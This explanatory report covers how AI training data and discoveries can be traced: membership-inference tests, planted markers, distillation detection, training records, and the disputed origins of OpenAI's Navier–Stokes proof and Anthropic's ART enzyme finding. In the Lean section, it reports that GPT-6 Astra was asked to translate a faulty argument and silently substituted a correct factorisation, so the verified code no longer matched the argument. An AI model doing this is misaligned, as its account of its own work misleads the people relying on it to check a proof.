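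In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts had been in the training data. Random selection would have found about 500, because half of all the candidate texts were in the training data. The result for many individual texts was close to arbitrary and could change with the order of the training data. Detection was easier when models trained on the same data repeatedly, and the AUC for one model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

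The models in these experiments had at most a billion weights, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models. An outsider who tests a commercial model also can't afford comparable reference models and may not see the probabilities. Hayes and colleagues report that weaker tests often barely beat chance. Some published tests reached an AUC of around 0.8, but they used recent texts as the examples from outside the training data, so they may have detected a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) examined tests that use only the words a model writes. Three existing tests scored close to 0.5, while a new one did about as well as tests that use probabilities.

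An illustrative example shows what such a test could tell the author. Assume that it flags 5% of texts that were in the training data and 1% of texts that were not, and that before the test the probability that her manuscript was included is 10%. Among 1,000 manuscripts like hers, 100 would be in the data and 900 would not:

| | In the training data | Not in the training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
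| Test flags the text | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Test does not flag it | 95 | 891 | 986 |

If the test flags her manuscript, the probability that it was in the data rises to 5 ÷ 14, or about 36%. That gives her good reason to ask for the company's records, although the manuscript was still probably not in the data. If the test does not flag it, the probability falls only to 95 ÷ 986, or about 9.6%. A company could not use this result to clear itself, because the test misses 95% of the texts that were in the data.

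Testing more texts would help. A second flagged paper would raise the probability to about 74% if the company took either all of her papers or none, and if the test's errors on different papers were independent. But the errors may well not be independent if she writes every paper in the same unusual style.

Hayes and colleagues could not get a model to reproduce any of the training texts that their test had correctly identified. They calculated that reproducing the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts. A text can leave a faint statistical trace in a model without the model being able to repeat it or having gained a skill from it.

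### Planting a marker in advance

Authors can make their texts easier to detect in a model's training data by hiding unusual strings in them before publication. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers put invented sequences into books and trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They detected long sequences, repeated many times, with an AUC of 0.75. They call this reliable, but it means that a sequence the model had never seen would score higher than one it was trained on about a quarter of the time.

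Developers often delete repeated text to improve their data, which may also remove the markers. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying the marker slightly each time, but acknowledges that a determined developer could still remove it. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) uses markers that steer a text's topic rather than its wording, and claims an AUC above 0.86 even after complete paraphrasing. But it takes the strength of its markers from earlier studies of membership inference, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

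Markers have an advantage over ordinary membership inference because random selection can provide the baseline for comparison. An author could generate 1,000 similar strings, publish one at random and keep the rest secret. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will assign that string the highest probability of the 1,000. She needs no reference models, but she needs access to the model's probabilities. She must also have put the string in her text before the company collected it, so the method can't help someone whose unmarked manuscript is already in dispute.

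### Detecting that one model learned from another

Models that name the wrong maker have prompted accusations of distillation, but a model's outputs can provide better evidence than what it calls itself. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of it. For each possible teacher, they collect outputs and calculate:

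score = earlier version's average surprise at the outputs − suspect model's average surprise

A suspect model probably learned from a particular teacher model if it assigns that teacher's outputs a much higher probability than its earlier version did, and if the increase is larger than for other teachers' outputs. In a test on seven public models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, the method picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates every time.

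In those tests the true teacher was always on the list. Deciding whether distillation took place at all was harder. The researchers set a cut-off using models they had distilled themselves, and it gave the right answer in 85.5% of those cases. The same cut-off was right only 53.6% of the time on the seven public models, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to 92.9% when they set the cut-off for each public model using the other six. An investigator would therefore want the suspect model's probabilities, a suitable earlier version, and known examples of distillation from the same teacher.

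The method also failed completely when it had DeepSeek-R1's final answers but not its reasoning. Companies that hide their models' reasoning therefore withhold what this test needs. Rawat and colleagues report signs that QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from DeepSeek-R1, but they call their findings on such unresolved cases preliminary. The models may have had several teachers, and those teachers may have learned from one another.

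Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, train comparison models, some on the teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers. In a small preliminary study with only one teacher and one type of student, their test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify the questions used for distillation. Distilled models tend to assign probabilities near 1 to more of the words they write when answering those questions than when answering new ones.

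### What a developer's records could prove

A developer with good records can answer many of these questions much more directly. A snapshot preserves the data as it was on a given date, and a training manifest lists which files went into each stage and in what order. With both, the developer can search for a manuscript and say when, if ever, the model trained on it. Some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but a summary cannot replace this search.

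Outsiders need some assurance that the developer has not altered the records. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. A developer can publish the code without revealing the file's contents, and an auditor who later receives the file can recompute the code to confirm that the file is the same. The code does not prove that the developer used the file for training or that it used nothing else.

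*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a proof of training data, a procedure a developer could use to convince a checker that certain data produced a certain set of weights. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a practical version. At each adjustment of the weights, a program records a code for the data and codes for the weights before and after. Each record depends on the previous one, so changing one later breaks the chain. The program repeats a random sample of the adjustments, about 1% in the tests, to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change.

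The system caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace enough data to sabotage a model. It lengthened training by at most 19% for models with up to two billion weights, but commercial training runs are far larger. Developers must run a disguised program during training, so the system cannot settle disputes about existing models. It also assumes that developers cannot tamper with the program, which runs on their own computers. It protects against false claims that a text was left out of training only when the checker has the training data as well as the model.

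Other systems replace this assumption with mathematical proofs that reveal nothing about the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one in which a developer commits to its data and weights, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about them. But Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider that proving the full training process of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. Their own system proves how a finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses, which does not show how the model acquired its abilities. The system produced the proofs for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights in 131 seconds.

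For a single dispute, letting an examiner search the data in confidence is more practical. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes giving this job to a language model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer. The model reads the private data, answers true-or-false questions and signs the answers. It could look for a paraphrased idea as well as an exact sentence, but it could also misjudge whether two arguments are the same.

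Honest record-keeping can't fill every gap in a model's training records. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that a developer could train on private data first and present the result as the starting point of a documented run. A list of training files may name a file's supplier but not where the supplier got it. If a company removed the names from users' conversations and kept no link to the originals, it may be unable to tell whose ideas they contained. If the data include another model's outputs, a full account of what the new model learned also requires the other model's training records, which may belong to a competitor.

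## The disputed origins of an AI proof and an AI biology finding

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI system had made a discovery. In each case, a scientist outside the company had already been using its tools to study the same subject. Both scientists had put unpublished work into those tools and wondered whether it had helped the system, but nobody has established that it did.

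### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids by applying Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid treated as a continuous substance. With constant density, and with each force counted per unit of mass, they amount to this at every point:

acceleration = effect of pressure differences + effect of viscosity + outside force

Viscosity is the internal friction that evens out differences in speed within a fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can still "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A mathematician can solve it by proving that smooth flows stay smooth without an outside force (versions A and B of the official problem), or by finding a flow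 that breaks down, with or without a smooth outside force (versions C and D). Removing viscosity gives the Euler equations, and many mathematicians regard finding a blowup in those equations as a step towards finding one in Navier–Stokes.

OpenAI says its effort began on 1 September, when its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The company had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and decided to try it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It ran many copies of the model as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of each problem. On the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows stay smooth, while others looked for a flow that breaks down.

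Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, showing in about 50 hours that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to other groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group of roughly 10,000 found a Navier–Stokes flow that blows up under a smooth outside force. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and check it.

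This account of how the proof was produced is fairly detailed, and it gives people a considerable role. They chose the problems, decided where to concentrate the agents and arranged the exchange of ideas. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper credits the proof jointly to mathematicians and AI models. The agents' logs could presumably provide much of the remaining detail, but the agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens. A person would need more than 700 years to read that without a break, so an examiner would have to search the logs for particular ideas.

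Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems. They used Claude and Codex extensively, according to Willison's summary of a public statement by Buckmaster. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster posted the result and his statement at 11:58 p.m. New York time on 7 September, according to Scientific American. OpenAI announced its own proof the next morning.

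Both sides agree that news of the pair's work reached OpenAI before its own effort began. Buckmaster writes that he asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt and that, after some delay, they agreed it had been in the previous few days, after the news arrived. That fits OpenAI's own date of 1 September.

They disagree about how detailed that information was. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports Buckmaster's claim that on 3 September he heard through Alpöge that OpenAI knew of their progress and had adopted the same method. The word "forced" alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else trying to produce a blowup with a smooth outside force.

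The proofs offer some evidence for both sides. Howlett writes in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, told reporters that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge. The two Euler results are also different theorems, since only Buckmaster and Alpöge's uses an outside force. But Howlett adds that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. The difference between the Euler proofs is therefore good evidence that the model could do original work on such problems, but weak evidence about where its Navier–Stokes method came from.

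The similarity has an obvious innocent explanation, which is that both teams could have drawn on the same earlier mathematics. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa first developed the forcing approach, and Buckmaster credits them with the ideas behind it. The European Mathematical Society describes OpenAI's strategy as closely related to one that those two and Fan Zheng had suggested, and notes that OpenAI's paper cites their work. Versions C and D of the official problem also allow an outside force, so agents working on them had a reason to consider forcing even if nobody had mentioned Buckmaster. A resemblance that came only from these shared sources would not show that OpenAI's system had used drafts by Buckmaster's team. Stronger evidence would be an unusual step or a mistake that appeared in both the drafts and OpenAI's proof but not in the published literature.

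### Four routes from earlier work to a new proof

Buckmaster and Alpöge's work could have helped OpenAI's system in four ways:

- Staff saw it and passed on what they had learned.
- Agents looked it up while they were working.
- Training absorbed it, so that the model was already better at such problems when the effort began.
- A rumour about it showed OpenAI which problem was worth trying.

OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the work became public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Bubeck also told reporters that the company had not used the pair's prompt, models or proof.

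Records could support these denials. A log of who had opened users' conversations would help show whether staff had read the drafts. The agents read a stored copy of the internet rather than the live one, so an examiner could search that copy for the drafts, and the agents' logs would show which pages they had opened. An employee who learned an idea in conversation might leave no such trace, but would still have had to pass it to the agents, most likely through a prompt. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all the prompts it had used, which would reveal whether anyone had told the agents to use a smooth outside force in the pair's particular way.

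These denials do not cover published work. The agents could read papers by Córdoba and his colleagues if the stored copy of the internet included them, and the model could have learned from them in training. Either would be an ordinary use of the literature, but would affect how much of the proof's central idea a reader credited to the model.

OpenAI acknowledges the rumour. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether OpenAI's could too. Executives say the effort cost millions of dollars.

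Even a vague rumour can be useful to someone with that much computing power. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* counts six Millennium problems that were still open. Suppose a company divides its agents equally between trying to prove and trying to disprove each of the six. Only a twelfth of them are looking for a Navier–Stokes blowup. If the company learns that somebody has found one, it can put all its agents on that task, twelve times as many, without seeing any of the proof. Willison compares this with computer security, where news of an unpatched flaw in a program may now be enough for someone to set agents to find it.

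How much the rumour helped depends on what OpenAI's staff knew when they moved the agents to Navier–Stokes. OpenAI attributes that decision to its success with the Euler equations. It also writes that it "later realized" the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. It says it contacted them after finishing its own proof because the rumour had led it to believe they had solved Navier–Stokes, but it does not say when it formed that belief. If staff already believed it when they moved the agents, the rumour probably encouraged them to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. Dated messages between staff could show what they believed at the time. A list of the model's training data would not help, because a rumour can change what people ask a model to do without changing the model.

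### Buckmaster's question about training

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put all the drafts for their project into Codex. He asked OpenAI's employees whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. They replied that the model had not looked up user data, which answered the question about access. He writes, "I asked again, about training, and I did not get an answer."

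The reply gives a production account instead of a provenance account. The employees may have been unable to give the latter, because people who run a model on a mathematical problem do not necessarily know which user data it was trained on months earlier. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the sessions were in the training data. Buckmaster drew no conclusion from it. He writes, "I do not know whether our data was used", and adds that he is accusing nobody.

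OpenAI addressed training publicly on 8 September and again the following evening, in a statement to The New York Times. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the second statement. The two statements differ in scope, although the second sounds like it withdraws the doubt expressed in the first.

| | 8 September | 9 September |
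|---|---|---|
| Whose activity | Buckmaster's and Alpöge's | Buckmaster's |
| What material | De-identified data derived from their use of OpenAI's products | Codex prompts |
| What period | No limit given | The last two months |
| OpenAI's position | A contribution is unlikely, but the company "cannot rule out" one | Any influence is "impossible", including through training |

The later denial covers the two months before 9 September, from about 9 July. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August and the drafts that followed it, which were presumably the most valuable. If the denial is accurate, the finished Euler proof did not reach the model through Buckmaster's prompts. However, the pair had been working for almost a year, and the denial doesn't cover their earlier drafts, which may have contained the approach without the final argument. It also doesn't mention Alpöge's sessions.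 Because it refers to prompts, it leaves some doubt about other material from Buckmaster's sessions, such as Codex's replies and any ratings he gave them.

Both statements could be true. If OpenAI waits several months before training on user data, recent prompts could not have influenced the model, but older ones might have. Or the company may have checked its records between the two statements. The quoted sentence gives no reason, so readers cannot tell whether either explanation is right. An auditor could fairly easily confirm a cut-off date for user data. The cut-off would have to apply to every version of the model that took part, because OpenAI continued training during the effort and switched the agents to newer versions as they became available.

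OpenAI's admission that it "cannot rule out" a contribution may also have been honest, if the company had kept no record linking the de-identified data to the users who supplied it. Willison complains that he doesn't know what AI companies mean when they say that they use data to improve their models. They could mean training on the text of conversations, or much less direct uses, such as counting which kinds of answers users reject. A model could easily learn an idea for a proof from the text of a conversation, but hardly from such a count.

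The terms of the mathematicians' accounts also affect whether their sessions could have been used for training. Mills reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. If both mathematicians' accounts were excluded under these rules, and OpenAI followed them, their sessions should not have contributed. The mathematicians could help narrow the question by publishing their account types and settings.

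Outsiders can't investigate the training route, or run even a weak membership test, because OpenAI has not released the model. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had produced. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that, after an independent advisory group called for fuller disclosure, OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and figures for how many problems the company had tried. These disclosures describe how the manuscripts were produced, so readers can learn little from them about the model's training data.

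If a system can settle hundreds of open questions in many branches of mathematics, as the October results suggest, it is easier to believe that it could solve Navier–Stokes without help from two people's drafts. But this concerns only what the model was able to do, and a capable model can still benefit from a good hint. Other mathematicians may also have discussed some of those questions with chatbots.

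Three points are documented: the pair had a related result before OpenAI's effort began, a rumour about it prompted that effort, and the two groups used similar methods for part of their work. Buckmaster also says that the drafts were in OpenAI's product, and OpenAI does not dispute that the pair used its products. This shows that the drafts could have helped, but not that they did. Popular AI (2026) criticises the company's closed model in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, but states that no evidence proves the model was trained on the private work. In November, Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, still called the suspicion plausible, chiefly because researchers now put so much unpublished work into AI tools. That makes such influence more likely in general, but it is not evidence about this particular model.

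### The ART enzymes

On 23 September, two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude had made a discovery in biology. Claude had found a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, beside a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase.

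Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) attributes the discovery to Claude working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that Anthropic told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases that nobody had characterised. About 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in roughly 21 hours. They narrowed about 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each.

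One agent noticed the repeats while looking at raw DNA sequences. It counted them, measured the gaps between them and searched the scientific literature for an earlier description. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agent spotted the repeats "by eye", which suggests that it noticed them while reading the sequence rather than by running a program written to find them. Anthropic's scientists then made the system in their laboratory and confirmed that the row of repeats produces distinct short RNA molecules. They don't yet know what the system does, and other scientists had not reviewed the work when Anthropic published it.

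Goel explains that somebody had already identified the enzyme in a jumbo (unusually large) phage. Claude appeared to have discovered the arrangement around the enzyme, which consists of the repeats and a second protein whose function is unknown.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had found that arrangement more than a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a reprint from The New York Times, gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022. His group has studied them since under the name "jumbotrons" but has not yet published its findings. The group has used Claude regularly for three years. Mestre gave Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons, and he and his colleagues uploaded further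 details while doing administrative work.

The evidence that Mestre made the finding first is fairly good. The newspaper's reporters examined messages, figures and other material documenting his research and his conversations with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the University of California, San Francisco, said he had discussed the systems with Mestre for years and that many people in the field knew of them. This supports Mestre's claims about what he knew and shared, but it doesn't show what Anthropic did with the conversations.

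Mestre suspects for two reasons that his work guided Claude. Jumbotrons are rare, and their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequence, so he doubts that the agents could have found them so quickly. The agents also used data from a 2022 experiment that recorded the viral RNA in an infected microbe. Mestre's group had analysed the same data a year earlier and told Claude about the unpublished results.

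Neither reason is strong alone. Knowing where to look greatly helps a person find a rare system, but 950 agents can examine all 200,000 enzymes. Both teams may have used the 2022 data simply because they needed evidence that the repeats produce RNA, and teams often choose the same experiment when few suitable ones exist. Mestre accepts that coincidences happen and that people in his field do similar work. He says nobody can settle the question without looking more closely at what Claude did.

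Anthropic replied on 27 September. It said that it knew of no published work describing the ART system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. This denial is broader than OpenAI's because it has no time limit and applies to every user. It is also easier to disprove, since a single transcript in the training data would be enough. Outsiders still have no evidence for it except the company's statement. They might also ask whether "transcripts" includes material derived from conversations, such as summaries or rewritten examples.

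The denial covers two of the four routes. If it is accurate, Anthropic did not train on Mestre's conversations, and the team that ran the search could not have read them. In the quoted statement, Anthropic does not say whether the agents could look up users' conversations, though nothing suggests that they could.

It also leaves open whether anyone on the team had heard about jumbotrons from other scientists. Shipman says the systems were widely known in the field, so the new laboratory's staff could have heard of them without access to any transcripts, though there is no evidence that they did. Part of the work may also have had a public source. In 2023 a company that Mestre had advised filed a patent application covering a number of reverse transcriptases, including his. Patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. If this one was published, Claude could have read about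 the enzymes there or learned of them in training, but the application may not have mentioned the repeats.

### What prompts and repeated searches could show

Anthropic's scientists did not publish their exact prompts, so outsiders cannot judge how much direction Claude received. The Irish Times reports that they gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, and Goel reports that they asked for "interesting" and uncharacterised ones. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* includes the company's statement that its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments. Instructions to look for anything unusual would leave the discovery to Claude, but instructions to look for repeated DNA beside enzymes from jumbo phages would give most of it away. The five examples could also give much of it away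 if they all came from closely related viruses.

The prompts and the decisive part of the search should be easy to check. Goel puts the whole analysis at about 210 million tokens, or roughly 220,000 per agent on average. That average is about the length of a long novel, so an examiner could read everything the successful agent wrote. She could see whether it found the repeats only after examining the sequence or seemed to be looking for them from the start, which would give her reason to look for a source in its prompt or training. If it found them only after examining the sequence, she could rule out an explicit hint in the session, but training might still have made the model more likely to find such a pattern.

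Anthropic's announcement describes a single team that does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. That training material is therefore part of the discovery's origins, even if it includes nothing from users. For example, a model trained on many examples of CRISPR would be more likely to recognise a similar row of repeats. That would be a legitimate source of the ability, but a reader would need to know about it to judge whether Claude would do as well in an area of biology where it had no special training.

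Repeating the search can show how far the discovery depended on luck. If ten further runs with the same instructions all missed the repeats, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the chance of finding them in any one run is below about 26%. The discovery would then be something Claude can do occasionally, and a biologist starting a similar search should not expect Claude to notice everything of interest.

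Ten such failures would be weaker evidence about where the discovery came from. A model that had learned Mestre's findings thoroughly should notice the repeats often. If it noticed them in half of all runs, the chance of ten failures in a row would be only about 1 in 1,000, so the failures would be good evidence against strong guidance from his work. But a faint influence might raise the chance of success to only 5% per run, and ten failures in a row would then happen about 60% of the time. A model that had never encountered his work might have the same 5% chance through luck and a general knowledge of CRISPR, so the failures could not distinguish a faint influence from none.

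A more informative experiment would compare models whose training differed in a known way. With Mestre's permission, Anthropic could fine-tune one copy of Claude on his drafts and another on drafts about unrelated enzymes, then run the same search many times with each. If the copy trained on his drafts found the repeats much more often, or described them in his terms, examiners could look for the same signs of his influence in the original run. This evidence would still be indirect, because fine-tuning on a few documents concentrates training on them much more than including them among billions of others does.

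According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford University team had separately described a system comparable to the discovery but distinct from it. If so, researchers were already close to this finding by several routes, which makes it less surprising that Claude and Mestre would both reach it.

### How the two researchers changed their use of the tools

Both men have changed how they use AI tools, although neither has shown that a company misused his data. Mestre said that Claude had completely changed the way he did science, and in August he started using Claude Science, a version for researchers. After Anthropic's announcement, he began winding down his projects with Claude and moving to other companies' models.

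Buckmaster has made a smaller change. In October, NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'* reported that he still uses Anthropic's tools and has access to Codex, but avoids entering ideas he considers original.

They changed their habits because they worried about what a company might do with unpublished work, not because the tools had started giving worse answers. A system with an excellent record of accuracy could therefore still lose them as users. OpenAI's description of a contribution as "unlikely" gives a researcher in their position little help. Suppose that help with an original idea saves her one month of work, while losing credit for the idea would set her back the equivalent of 50 months. She should use the tool for it only if the chance of losing credit that way is below 1 in 50, and "unlikely" could mean a chance well above or far below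 that.

Moving to another company's model, as Mestre is doing, protects researchers only if that company handles users' data better, and they usually have to take its word for that too. Withholding original ideas from the model, as Buckmaster does, works regardless of how the company behaves, but researchers lose the model's help where it may be most valuable. Other people can also still disclose the ideas. Buckmaster points out that expert reviewers of research proposals have to summarize them, and he suspects that some use language models for this. An applicant whose ideas reached a company that way would have no account settings to change and no record of the session to show anyone.

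## Proofs and devices that can be checked without being explained

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so readers can find out whether the theorem in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is true without knowing where the proof came from. Engineers can likewise measure whether a circuit works without knowing how it was designed. How far such checks can replace an explanation of where an output came from depends on what they check, and mathematicians and philosophers were already arguing about this in the 1970s.

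### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a new proof. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours, if one existed, would contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that none of them could occur in such a map.

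Nobody could realistically check the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning read through and verify it. He argued that accepting Appel and Haken's result meant relying partly on a computer experiment, which changed what "proof" meant. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form and is better only because people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

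Tymoczko's comparison fits a language model that announces a theorem better than it fits Appel and Haken's program, which followed a procedure they had designed. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability is not part of what a proof is. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way of checking proofs without changing the concept of proof.

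In 2005 Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, wrote the whole proof of the four color theorem in the language of Coq, a program that checks each logical step. This removed most of the practical worry about whether the proof was correct, though it made the proof no easier to understand. Readers no longer had to trust software written for this one theorem, only Coq's much smaller checking program, which many other people had used for other proofs.

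### What Lean certifies

Lean works much like Coq. An author writes definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks that the statement follows from the definitions and a few standard axioms. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or a program guessing at random wrote the proof. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", or assume something by adding an axiom, but an examiner can use Lean to check whether the proof depends on either.

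Someone still has to read the statement and the definitions to check that they mean what the author intended. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of how they can fail to. Suppose a textbook refers to the smallest natural number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. Lean's standard library has an operation that finds the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, but it returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation treats *n* as 0, and Lean then accepts a theorem about a number that does not exist as the textbook defines it.

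The written proof may also differ from the one Lean checked. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument for a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to translate the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who knew only that the translation had passed might have believed the faulty argument.

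Lean's acceptance also carries no information about where an idea came from.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the two and found that they did not match. One mismatch concerns an operation that turns one smooth function into another. The proof has to limit how sharply the new function can vary, which it does by bounding the new function's derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on) in terms of the old one's. For any whole number *m*, the two versions are:

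paper: new function's derivatives up to order *m* ≤ constant × old function's derivatives up to order *m* + 4

Lean: new function's derivatives up to order *m* ≤ constant × old function's derivatives up to order *m* + 5

The Lean version is weaker because it requires information about one more derivative than the paper's version does. The argument contains an infinite sum, and the paper uses just enough derivatives to make it converge.

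The other mismatch is in the part of the proof that shows two solutions of the same flow problem must be identical. Here the paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two flows' velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and the Lean proof reaches it by a substantially different argument. It replaces a theorem the paper cites with a more elementary one, perhaps because that was easier to write in Lean.

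Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean's acceptance of the code does not show that the written proof is right, so mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They examined only two estimates closely, which does not show how much of the paper differs from the Lean proof, but they expect more mismatches. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about each estimate, it described the discrepancy in about three minutes, though confirming such a finding by hand takes far longer.

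Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study at the University of Cambridge, thinks the Lean code accurately represents a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, so the mismatch between the code and the paper is unlikely to invalidate the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, which is reasonable as far as the theorem is concerned. OpenAI had described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which does not strictly imply that the code follows the paper's reasoning.

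But if there are two proofs, each may need its own account of how it was produced. OpenAI's internal model found the written proof, and GPT-6 Astra wrote the Lean version. Where the Lean proof takes a different route, Astra may have found that route itself or taken it from material the agents had left out of the paper. The published account of the 10,000 agents doesn't show which, so a reader can't tell how much of the argument Lean checked came from the agents.

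Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can decide, for every mathematical text, whether a faithful translation into Lean is possible. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it doesn't stop careful readers from checking particular theorems, and they are still needed. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. It had checked the translations mainly with other AI systems. Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy examined the book's statements and concluded that none was accurate.

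### What mathematicians still want from the paper

A correct theorem may teach mathematicians very little if they can't follow its proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but had so far learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. OpenAI offers a rough picture of the solution, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti as it speeds up. This picture describes the flow that blows up, but mathematicians have to understand the proof to know whether the same method could work without an outside force.

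An expert who reads a proof can tell what earlier ideas it builds on, which a Lean check cannot show, but not how the system came by them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses OpenAI's proof of a theorem that he had left open in 2016, when he proved a weaker version. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because there was supposedly a Lean version. He could see that it started where his own paper had stopped and went further using techniques probably known to specialists in neighbouring fields. He found the accompanying document about the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.

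### The Yang–Mills proof that outsiders could not see

Outsiders can run a Lean check only if they have the code. On the evening of 8 September, *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reported that anyone could check Buckmaster and Alpöge's published Lean proofs, while OpenAI had only described its own result to reporters. OpenAI's proof and code soon became public too. Outsiders waited much longer after OpenAI's next claim about a Millennium problem.

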